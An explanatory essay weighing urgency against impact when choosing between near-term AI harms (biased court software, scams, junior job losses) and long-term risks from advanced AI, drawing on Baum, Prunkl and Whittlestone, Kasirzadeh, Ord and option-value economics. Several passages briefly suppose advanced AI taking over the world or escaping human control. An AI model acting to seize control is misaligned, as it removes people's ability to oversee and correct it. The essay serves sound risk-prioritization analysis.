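# Urgency versus Impact: Choosing Between AI's Near-Term and Long-Term Problems

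## The claim, its terms and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two broad sets of problems, and work on both draws on the same limited supply of researchers, grants and political attention. The first set concerns systems that exist or soon will. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gave as examples the automation of race and gender bias, excessive violence from military robots, and injuries from self-driving cars and medical machines (Baum 2016). The second set concerns machines smarter than people across a wide range of tasks, which some researchers fear could take over the world and kill everyone. Baum has written several papers on the dispute over which set should come first.

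Suppose a team of five has funding for one year. It could audit a program that courts use to evaluate offenders, show that the program treats Black defendants more harshly, and press for a fix. Or it could study how people could keep control of a machine far more capable than they are, which might arrive in five years or in a hundred. The program's victims can be identified, and the audit has a fair chance of producing a visible result within the year. The research on control could matter to everyone alive and everyone born later, or it could prove irrelevant because no such machine is ever built.

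Baum (2020) wrote in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* that "the near term has (arguably; see below) the mildest impacts on human society", while the long term has the most extreme. Baum also called the near term "(arguably) the most urgent, the long term the least urgent". Medium-term AI falls in between on both. If both comparisons hold, a team that prioritizes urgency will work on different problems from a team that prioritizes impact.

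The word "arguably" is an important qualifier in both places. Baum explains the first use by saying that near-term impacts are mildest if one compares how each period's AI affects the society of its own time, which is only one of three ways of counting impact that he describes. He does not explain the second use or define urgency.

Debating the claim requires defining three terms. Impact is how much good or harm an issue does, and anyone estimating it has to specify which people and periods they are counting. Urgency is how much is lost by acting later instead of now. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one project is certain to save 2,000 lives and another has one chance in 10,000 of saving 100 million, their expected values are 2,000 and 10,000 lives. If the second project's chance is instead one in 100,000, its expected value falls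 to 1,000 lives, less than the first project's. Much of the dispute over AI depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten.

### Six dimensions and two definitions

Baum lists six dimensions that can separate the near, medium and long term, and impact and urgency are the last two. The simplest is the date, with the near term running from one year to another and the later periods following. Feasibility is how hard the AI is to build, from what engineers can already do to what would be most difficult. Certainty is closely related, and runs from systems that people clearly can build to speculative ones. Capability is how sophisticated the AI is. The medium term is in the middle on every dimension. Baum also tied the scheme to 2019 and 2020, when he was writing, and expected what falls in each period to change. A system that needed a research breakthrough at that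 time becomes near-term AI once the breakthrough has happened and the path to building it is clear.

Six dimensions are too many for one definition, so Baum defines near-term AI by one of them, feasibility, and long-term AI by another, capability. Near-term AI is AI that already exists, or that developers are actively working on with a clear path to building and deploying it. It needs no major research breakthrough. Long-term AI is AI with at least human-level general intelligence, meaning that it can think across many domains.

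He allowed the mismatch because the two sides of the debate he was writing about care about different things. Those who favor attention to near-term AI often stress that it is feasible and certain, while those who favor attention to long-term AI stress how capable the machines could be and how much they could change the world. He considered defining long-term AI by its large or transformative effects, which would include narrow systems that cause mass unemployment. He decided against it because "large" and "transformative" are vague and current systems arguably already fit them.

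Defining near-term and long-term AI by capability does not set a date for either. Near-term AI can last a very long time. The United States plans to fly its B-52H bombers, which date from the 1960s, through the 2050s, and Baum imagined one carrying today's algorithms for its whole remaining service. This is plausible, since a 2016 report found American nuclear weapon systems still using 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. Long-term AI can also come soon. The surveys of AI researchers that Baum collected gave estimates spread over many decades, some quite early. He doubted that the respondents, mostly computer scientists, had any special skill at forecasting, and thought the question might have no experts at all. But he wrote that if the early estimates were right, long-term AI might appear within 25 years.

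Under these definitions, if developers ever have a clear path to human-level AI, that system will be both near-term and long-term AI, though Baum does not draw this conclusion. The team of five would then be choosing between two kinds of harm rather than two periods.

### Presentists and futurists

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) named the two camps presentists and futurists. Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. Baum called the division a generalization, since some experts accept both claims.

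The best-known presentist line comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu. Fortune (2016) reports that he told a conference in March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," but that he was concerned about robots taking people's jobs. In a longer version of the comparison, reproduced in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), Ng allows that overpopulation on Mars might be a pressing issue in hundreds of years, with people dying of pollution, but objects that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". This is a claim about what present work can achieve, and it leaves open how large the problem could eventually be.

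The legal scholar Ryan Calo appeals to urgency instead. In a passage that Baum quotes, Calo argues that the "numerous pressing challenges" that AI already poses or will pose very soon deserve attention before long-term AI.

The text futurists usually cite is half a century older. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine far surpassing human intelligence would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Futurists tend to dwell on this condition, but Good also thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

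Baum traces the split to the failure of early predictions. Researchers such as Good and Marvin Minsky had predicted that machines would soon think at a human level. When this didn't happen, most of the field turned to narrow systems built for particular tasks and grew wary of talk about more ambitious ones. The dispute revived in the 2010s for two reasons. Deep learning, a method of training large artificial neural networks, began to produce major applications, which gave people more near-term AI to worry about and also made the dramatic forecasts look more plausible. And in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines smarter than people could be catastrophic. Critics soon pushed back. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, called such fears "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today",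 and pointed to racial bias in the software that evaluates offenders. Baum cites a similar split in nanotechnology, where most researchers wanted attention and funding for existing work at the expense of long-term possibilities.

The camps also have different reasons for their positions. Many presentists are scientists and engineers who regard long-term AI as speculative and untestable, and therefore as poor science, whatever its effects on society might be. Some futurists want to build general intelligence. Others believe that future lives count as much as present ones, and focus on AI because they think it could alter the whole course of civilization. Baum describes this second group as holding that AI able to take over the world deserves attention as long as its probability is above zero. That conclusion is stronger than expected value supports. Any outcome with a probability above zero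 enters the calculation, but whether it outweighs a present harm depends on how large the probability is and how much a year's work by five people would change it.

### An argument about dates

The labels can lead people to argue about when advanced AI will come, even when they disagree about something else. In 2016, for example, Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, had the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, ask 193 of its fellows when we will achieve superintelligence. The question used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. No respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable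 horizon" and presented the result as evidence that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was imminent and had said so in his book. Bostrom even suspected that the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late dates. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. A researcher who feared superintelligence could therefore give the same answer as one who dismissed it, so the survey can't be used to tell them apart.

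Etzioni also did not ask his respondents about harm, whereas Bostrom had. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of Bostrom's respondents, drawn from the most cited researchers in the field, gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. They also observe that dismissing risks beyond the 25-year horizon would mean ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

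In remarks published in the magazine Inverse, Etzioni called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. Russell also expected a wait of more than 25 years. They disagreed about whether a danger that far off deserved work in 2016, and a poll about arrival dates could not settle that.

### What the two labels bundle together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, read the exchange in much the same way: Etzioni and Bostrom differ over how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, blame the labels themselves. "Near-term" and "long-term" sound like points on a calendar, but in practice they combine at least four separate choices:

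- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to work on well-understood issues or speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree. In this list, "impacts" refers to when effects occur and "extremity" to their size, whereas Baum uses "impact" to mean size. Urgency is not one of the four, although Prunkl and Whittlestone note that preparing for advanced AI will seem more urgent to someone who expects rapid progress.

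They think the bundling does two kinds of damage. Researchers may overlook problems that fit neither label. An algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations, and applications that depend on personal data could permanently change what people regard as private. Anyone who assumes that long-term effects must come from advanced AI will miss these lasting effects of current technology.

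The other kind of damage is that people misread each other's reasons. One researcher may work on current systems because she puts people alive today first, another because he thinks advanced AI is too remote to predict, and a third because she believes today's problems are as serious as any to come. News that advanced AI was close would give the second researcher a reason to change his plans, but would give much less reason to someone concerned about people already being harmed.

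This objection partly applies to Baum, whose definitions mix feasibility with capability. It is less serious for him than for ordinary debate, because he says which measure he is using at each end. The hard choice remains even after the labels are unbundled. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that working on problems with extreme effects and working on those that are certain and well understood are "somewhat in tension", and suggest that this may be a central cause of the divide. They think some research can be both high in stakes and grounded in current trends. Baum has a similar hope for medium-term AI, which he thinks both camps might come to see as important.

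### Soon and urgent

The word "near-term" also encourages people to treat a harm that comes soon as urgent. A hospital might plan to retire a faulty diagnostic program in two weeks, when any repair would take three months. The harm is happening now, but even a repair started today would come too late to prevent any of it. Waiting loses nothing, so the repair is not urgent, however bad the harm is.

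A distant harm can also require work now. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody knows how long a defense would take to develop. When to start depends on both the date of the harm and the time needed to prepare and carry out a solution. Russell also argues that, because people are already putting enormous resources into building more capable AI, a better comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

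The asteroid's date is known and its harm is certain, but neither is true of advanced AI. Russell's example does not show that work on advanced AI is urgent, only that distance alone cannot rule out urgency. If a danger is 30 years away and a remedy takes 25 to 35 years to develop, starting today may already be late. If the remedy takes five years and starting early would not improve it, waiting a decade may do almost no harm. The court program from the opening example is a near-term problem, but it is urgent because each month of delay adds prison time that no later repair can give back.

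## How to count impact, and whether near-term impacts are the mildest

The program that scores offenders harms defendants in court today. It may also create rules, records and habits that last long after the court replaces it. Anyone comparing its impact with that of a much more capable future machine has to decide whether to count those later effects.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum describes three ways of counting impact:

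- Same-period counting: judge each period's AI by its effect on the society of that period.
- Present-weighted counting: give future effects less weight than present ones, or count only people who are alive now.
- All-period counting: judge each period's AI by its effects on its own period and on every later one.

Baum uses same-period counting but grants that the alternatives have merits. He supposes that AI will tend to affect society more as it becomes more capable, spreads further and takes on more consequential tasks, so he expects near-term impacts to be the mildest. If progress stalled, or if governments kept advanced systems away from important decisions, near-term impacts might not be the mildest, even under same-period counting.

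### One example counted three ways

Suppose, for illustration, that near-term AI does 10 units of harm to near-term society, medium-term AI does 50 to medium-term society, and long-term AI does 300 to long-term society. Under same-period counting, near-term AI is the mildest.

If near-term effects get full weight, medium-term effects a tenth of that weight and long-term effects a hundredth, the totals become 10, 5 and 3, so near-term AI has the largest impact.

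All-period counting includes the harm that each period's AI does in later periods. Suppose near-term AI does 10 units of harm in the near term, 20 in the medium term and 200 in the long term, for a total of 230. Suppose medium-term AI does 50 in the medium term and 150 in the long term, for a total of 200. Long-term AI stays at 300 because no later period follows it. Counted this way, medium-term AI is the mildest, even though near-term AI does the least harm in its own period.

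| Way of counting | Near-term AI | Medium-term AI | Long-term AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-period | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| Present-weighted | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| All-period | 230 | 200 | 300 |

The all-period totals include the later harms as if they were certain. If each has only a 50 percent chance of happening, the expected totals are 120, 125 and 300, and near-term AI is the mildest again. With these numbers, near-term AI is the mildest unless the chance is above about 57 percent. So anyone who claims that today's AI has the larger impact because its effects last needs evidence that they will last.

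All-period counting also makes it easy to count the same harm twice. Near-term AI might do its 200 units of long-term harm by leaving behind weak safety rules that later let developers build dangerous long-term AI. Those 200 units would then be part of the 300 that long-term AI causes. Comparing the totals would still make sense, but adding them would count those 200 units twice.

### Discounting and people alive today

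Economists who discount the future at an annual rate r multiply an effect t years away by a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t. At 3 percent, this weight falls to a tenth after about 78 years and to a hundredth after about 156. The weights in the example therefore suit someone who uses a 3 percent rate and expects long-term AI to take a century and a half.

Suppose someone expects advanced AI soon, with medium-term AI 10 years away and long-term AI 25. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the total impacts of near-, medium- and long-term AI are about 10, 37 and 143, so near-term AI is still the mildest. It would have the largest impact only at a rate above about 17 percent. Baum defines long-term AI by what it can do, so it could arrive soon. Discounting therefore favors near-term AI only if advanced AI is far off or the rate is very high.

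There are several reasons to discount future impacts. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. An unrelated disaster might prevent a future benefit from arriving. More controversially, some economists give well-being less weight simply because it comes later. At 3 percent a year, one death today would count as much as about 19 deaths a century from now, which is hard to justify to the people who would die. Defenders can reply that giving every future person full weight might require people today to make almost unlimited sacrifices.

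Someone who cares only about people alive now can still give priority to long-term AI, because a child born this year could easily live to see AI that arrives in 25 or 50 years. If two-thirds of the people long-term AI would harm are alive today, its impact falls from 300 units to 200, still far more than near-term AI's 10. Baum's presentists also don't have to hold the moral view that only people alive now count, since many of them simply doubt that anyone can do useful work on long-term AI yet.

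Counting only people alive today also has the awkward consequence that if a company buried poison that would leak in 200 years, the leak would not count at all. A broader person-affecting view avoids this by holding that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, whenever that person lives. It would count the harm that today's AI does to people born in 2060, but not the absence of people who are never born. That exclusion matters most when judging how bad extinction would be.

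The broader view has its own difficulty, the non-identity problem. A major policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Someone born into an unequal society in 2060 might never have existed under a fairer policy. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the unfair policy made her worse off. Many philosophers take this as a reason to count the harm even though no particular person would have been better off without it.

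### How the effects of today's AI could last

Effects can last through institutions. Baum notes that policy institutions are often durable, so bodies that governments set up for near-term AI may still be operating when long-term AI arrives. Baum adds that judging whether an institution will survive may require understanding what happens to it in the medium term. Methods for making current systems safer may also provide a foundation for later ones. Lasting effects can therefore be good as well as bad, and a total across all periods has to include both.

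Inequality can last because it reinforces itself. Suppose a lending program gives low scores to people from a poor district. Fewer of them get loans, fewer start businesses, and the district stays poor. A later program trained on the district's records gives its residents low scores too. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn of this kind of lasting inequality, but they treat it as an open research question and do not estimate how likely it is.

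Some effects could last because early choices close off later ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence over society to AI, cites a 2002 argument by Bostrom, who described a future in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or core values. This might take a long time, but he thought near-term choices could decide whether it starts.

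### Existential risk by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that harms from ordinary AI systems could build up into an existential catastrophe. Most writers on the subject imagine what she calls a decisive route, in which one extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On her accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

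The process begins when different AI systems damage different parts of society, such as elections or labor markets. The damage spreads to whatever depends on those parts, and damage from separate sources combines. For example, a government may struggle to contain a financial panic if fake videos have already made people distrust official announcements. Each round of damage leaves institutions less able to repair themselves. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect can be irreversible.

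Kasirzadeh illustrates the route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she does not give it a probability.

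If the route is real, near-term AI's total impact across all periods is larger. It is unclear how much larger, because the scenario also depends on everything that companies and governments deploy between now and 2040. Today's systems would be responsible for a large share of the scenario's harm only if the damage they do is hard to undo.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilizations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. She replies that modern societies are far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but weaker evidence that they are irreversible, since supply chains and economies largely recovered.

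The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because it leads researchers to look for critical thresholds and early warning signs. She acknowledges that the monitoring systems still need significant development. Until they exist, nobody can tell how close a society is to a threshold, or replace the invented 200 in the example with a defensible estimate.

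In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In both, he says, societies slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and demand new policies, which can slow or reverse a trend.

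This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička is right that she gives little attention to successful resistance, though he also thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict. His argument makes a steady slide into collapse less plausible without ruling out other ways near-term AI could do lasting damage.

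Gradual harm could give near-term AI a large total impact across all periods even if the collapse Kasirzadeh describes never happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the argument that current AI is dangerous mainly in combination with human failings such as poor decisions and belief in hype. If so, serious harm is more likely than existential harm, but serious harm can still last for decades.

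### What incident counts can measure

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can help replace the 10 in the example with a better number, but it cannot show that near-term impacts are the mildest, because nobody can measure the impact of AI that does not yet exist.

The most widely cited figures are counts of incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the totals from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and it had recorded fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically collects news reports in several languages. Its monthly count reached 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

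The OECD monitor therefore finds almost as many incidents in a typical month as the database recorded in a year. Much of the difference comes from method. Human editors check each database entry, which improves quality but slows additions, and Stanford HAI warns that the database's coverage favors English-language media and highly visible cases. TIME explains that the database also relies on news coverage, so part of the rise in recorded incidents reflects greater media attention.

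*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026. Many concern Kosovo because Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, searched for older cases that foreign media had missed. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The batch also leaves out several late-July incidents involving AI agents, which the editors had not yet processed.

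Even a complete count would not measure impact, because every incident adds one to the total regardless of severity. One entry in Atherton's list concerns a name-reading system that reportedly skipped some graduates and announced others wrongly at an Arizona college ceremony. Another concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. Other entries include wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and an elderly Canadian's loss of nearly $1 million to a scam that reportedly used a fake video of the prime minister.

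The records are more useful for learning which kinds of harm reach the news. Scams and impersonation are the largest group in Atherton's list, with 27 entries, followed by political influence operations, with 25. MIT researchers who track the same database report that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. A team deciding which present harms to investigate could start with these records, but would need other evidence to estimate how many people each harm affects.

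### Young workers and the dispute over the cause

Employment records cover far more people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compared employment in the more and less exposed occupations from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

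The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three.

These two changes produce the study's main figure. If the exposed occupations started with 1,000 young workers, they now have 890. If they had kept pace with the less exposed occupations, they would have 1,100. The shortfall is 210 workers, or 19 percent of 1,100. This is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of young people's jobs. In July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and more experienced workers show no comparable gap.

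*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes remote work as a different explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, which makes beginners less attractive to hire. The occupations that moved most easily to remote work are also largely the ones most exposed to AI, so researchers who look only at AI can mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

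To separate them, Lambert and Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries between 2017 and 2025. Estimated separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When the two were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They illustrate the size of the remote-work effect by comparing financial analysts with construction carpenters, who can rarely work from home. By 2025, about one in 20 new analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior, relative to carpenters.

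Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, but other work has produced similar findings. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. The gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and it kept widening into 2026. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers, which remote work alone would not explain. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of it emerged before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the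 cause.

The two teams also measured different things. One followed the number of young people in work, while the other followed the junior share of new hires and stopped in 2025. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which reviews the conflicting studies, concludes that how much AI reduces demand for junior workers remains unresolved. Estimates of near-term impact should therefore attribute only part of the 19 percent gap to AI, and possibly only a small part.

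Lambert and Schindler note that people gain much of their experience in early jobs, so a lasting fall in junior hiring, whatever its cause, would leave fewer experienced workers later. Counting impact only in the period when hiring falls would miss that loss.

### A small harm with better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of freelance writers on one online labor platform. The study found that four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs had declined by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, or about $104 for a writer who had been earning $2,000 a month. Slow changes such as the spread of remote work are a less likely explanation over such a short period.

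The harm is real but modest, and it fell on a small group. It also came from an early chatbot, so it is weak evidence of the effect of today's much more capable systems on writers. The same report describes research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. A full count of impact must include those gains, but they compensate the writers only if the writers can do the new work.

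### Opinions about two years and ten years

None of these studies compares the harm that AI does now with the harm it may do later. A survey by the World Economic Forum, which organizes the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, covers both. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks by how severe respondents expect them to be over the next two years and the next ten. The table's ten-year rank for cyber insecurity comes from the Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

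| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |

AI climbs 25 places in the World Economic Forum's risk ranking between the two horizons, the sharpest rise of any risk. This fits Baum's claim that the impacts of AI will grow. But the ranking records what more than 1,300 respondents expect, not measured harm. It also does not show how much worse one risk is than another.

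The low two-year rank is especially easy to misread. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see harms from AI as distant or count them under other risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict. Someone worried about AI-generated propaganda may have scored misinformation high and AI low. When respondents picked the single top risk for 2026, 4 percent chose AI, placing it eighth. A small but very worried group can affect that ranking more than it affects an average of everyone's scores.

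The ten-year rank may not refer to long-term AI either. A respondent could expect much worse harm by 2036 just because more employers, armies and criminals will use the kinds of systems that exist today.

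## How to measure urgency: what is lost by waiting

To decide when to start work on a problem, a team needs to estimate what it would lose by waiting. The size of the problem's impact is not enough to decide this. One respondent to the World Economic Forum's survey might rank AI fifth over ten years and still think that work can wait until year nine, while another might rank it thirtieth over two years and want work to begin this month.

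The loss from waiting, which measures urgency, is the value of acting now minus the value of taking the same action later. If a project is worth V(0) when started today and V(t) when started t years from now, waiting t years loses V(0) − V(t). Dividing by t gives the loss per year of delay. Suppose an audit of the program that scores offenders would prevent a total of 60 years of unjustified imprisonment across all defendants if it began today, and 48 if it began a year from now. The loss is then 12 years of imprisonment per year of delay. The loss can also be negative, which means that waiting would improve the project. For example, if the court will publish its records next spring, an audit that starts now may waste months on guesswork that a later audit would avoid.

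A common error is to compare acting now with never acting, rather than with acting later. The audit would prevent 60 years of imprisonment in total, but postponing it by a year puts only 12 of those 60 at risk. An advocate who claims that a year's delay would lose all 60 has confused the audit's impact with its urgency.

How much weight a team should give to urgency depends on whether it can do both jobs. In an online reply to *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?* (jackchang110, 2023), Charlie Guthmann imagines two buttons. One produces 1 unit of benefit and works only during the next year. The other produces 2 units and works for the next two years. You can press one button a year, and each only once. Pressing the 1-unit button first earns 3 units in total, while pressing the 2-unit button first earns only 2, because the 1-unit button has stopped working by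 the second year. If you could press only one button ever, you should choose the 2-unit button, because the short deadline does not make the other one more valuable.

### What raises the cost of delay and what lowers it

Continuing harm, like the court program's, is the simplest reason to hurry. A closing window can matter before any harm occurs. A researcher who objects to a clause in a draft law may need only one good meeting to change it before the legislature votes, but a new law afterward. Other losses are irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so a safety test is much more useful in the week before release than in the week after. When preparation takes a long time, as with Russell's asteroid, work has to start earlier to be useful.

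Less is lost by waiting if knowledge improves or more people begin to help in the meantime. A team that waits may learn that it had picked the wrong problem, or find a new tool that does a year's work in a week. Someone else may solve the problem, or it may go away by itself. Stan Pinsent, another participant in the jackchang110 discussion, suggests discounting the expected value of work on non-urgent problems for this reason. But later helpers are useful only if they arrive while the problem can still be solved, and they may not arrive in time if they are also waiting for someone else.

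### Option value

Economists can calculate what waiting to learn is worth, using a method that goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the paper's basic model, a landowner can preserve or develop her land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. She doesn't know how valuable the preserved land will be in the second period, but she will find out before that period starts.

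Suppose developing a piece of land now brings 15 units in the first period and 60 in the second. Preserving it brings nothing in the first period and either 0 or 100 in the second, with equal probability. An owner who ignores the chance to learn sees that preservation is worth 50 on average in the second period and development is worth 60. She expects to develop eventually, so she starts now, for a total of 75. An owner who waits to learn the land's value will preserve it if it is worth 100 and develop it for 60 if it isn't. Her average is 80, so waiting is better even though development has the higher average in both periods.

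Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of learning as a difference. With P for the second-period value of preservation, D for that of development and E for expected value, it is:

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

In the example this is 80 − 60 = 20. It can't be negative, because an owner who sees the answer before choosing can always make the choice she would have made without it. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

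Waiting gains the owner a net 5 units, because learning is worth 20 but she gives up 15 units of first-period income. Fisher treated the value of learning as formally equivalent to the value of being able to postpone an investment, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the two. In this example, if developing now brought 25 units in the first period instead of 15, learning would still be worth 20, but the owner should develop at once.

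Option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD adds that a policy's costs can be irreversible, just like the damage it prevents. For example, a company that buys fishing boats cannot easily put them to another use.

Option value therefore favors choices that are easier to undo, and waiting is not always one of them. A government can reverse a six-month delay on releasing an open-weight model, but it cannot get the model back after release. However, a government that builds a large agency around a mistaken theory of the danger may also be stuck with it. The team of five cannot recover a year however they spend it, but skills in testing AI systems would transfer to another problem more easily than a year's work on a safeguard for one speculative design.

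### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord suggests giving priority to risks to humanity that are "soon, sudden, and sharp". A sudden risk does its damage quickly, as a fast-spreading pandemic would, whereas climate change gives the public and governments more time to react. A sharp risk is unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters that serve as warnings. A reply to jackchang110 quotes and summarizes the passage.

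Ord gives three reasons for dealing with sooner risks first:

- People can deal with later risks later, but they have no such chance with risks that strike soon.
- Later risks will probably attract more resources, as humanity becomes more powerful and more people recognize the danger.
- People can see more clearly what to do about a risk that is close, so their work is less likely to go in the wrong direction.

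The points about resources and clarity overlap with neglectedness and tractability in the ITN framework, a common method for comparing problems. The claim that people can deal with later risks later is directly about urgency, but it holds only if the remedy can be ready in time. The latest date when work can usefully begin is therefore a better guide to urgency than the date of the disaster.

Suddenness and sharpness help to estimate that starting date. People have time to respond if a disaster unfolds slowly or if smaller disasters come before the large one. If it is sudden and no smaller ones precede it, they have to finish all the work in advance.

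A harm's slowness helps only if people notice the damage and can still act on it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harm, institutions become less able to repair themselves over time. Under Ord's test, that scenario would rank below a sudden machine takeover, but the last chance to prevent the accumulating harm might come earlier. The test is also of little use for a harm like the court program's, which is already happening and is far smaller than a catastrophe. The loss from delay can be estimated for both kinds of harm, though with much less confidence for a catastrophe.

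### When work on a distant risk is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) identifies one effect that makes such work more valuable later and four that can make it more valuable now.

The effect that favors waiting is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have done more good. She could not have known any of this when she started, but she would have depended less on luck if she had worked later. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

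Course setting favors early work because an effort heading in the wrong direction wastes more the longer it continues. If a movement is training specialists for one risk when it should be training generalists, it is much better to find out after two years than after twenty.

Self-improvement also brings more benefit the earlier it happens. Ord's example is an organization that improves its fundraising from $10,000 a year to $1 million. Each year of delay costs it $990,000. This loss builds up steadily, like the loss from a continuing harm, even though the danger the organization works on may be decades away.

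Growth increases the amount of work people can do later. Money invested at a real return of 3 percent doubles in about 23 years. Recruiting can produce faster growth for a while, and Ord suggests that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours later. He warns that very rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

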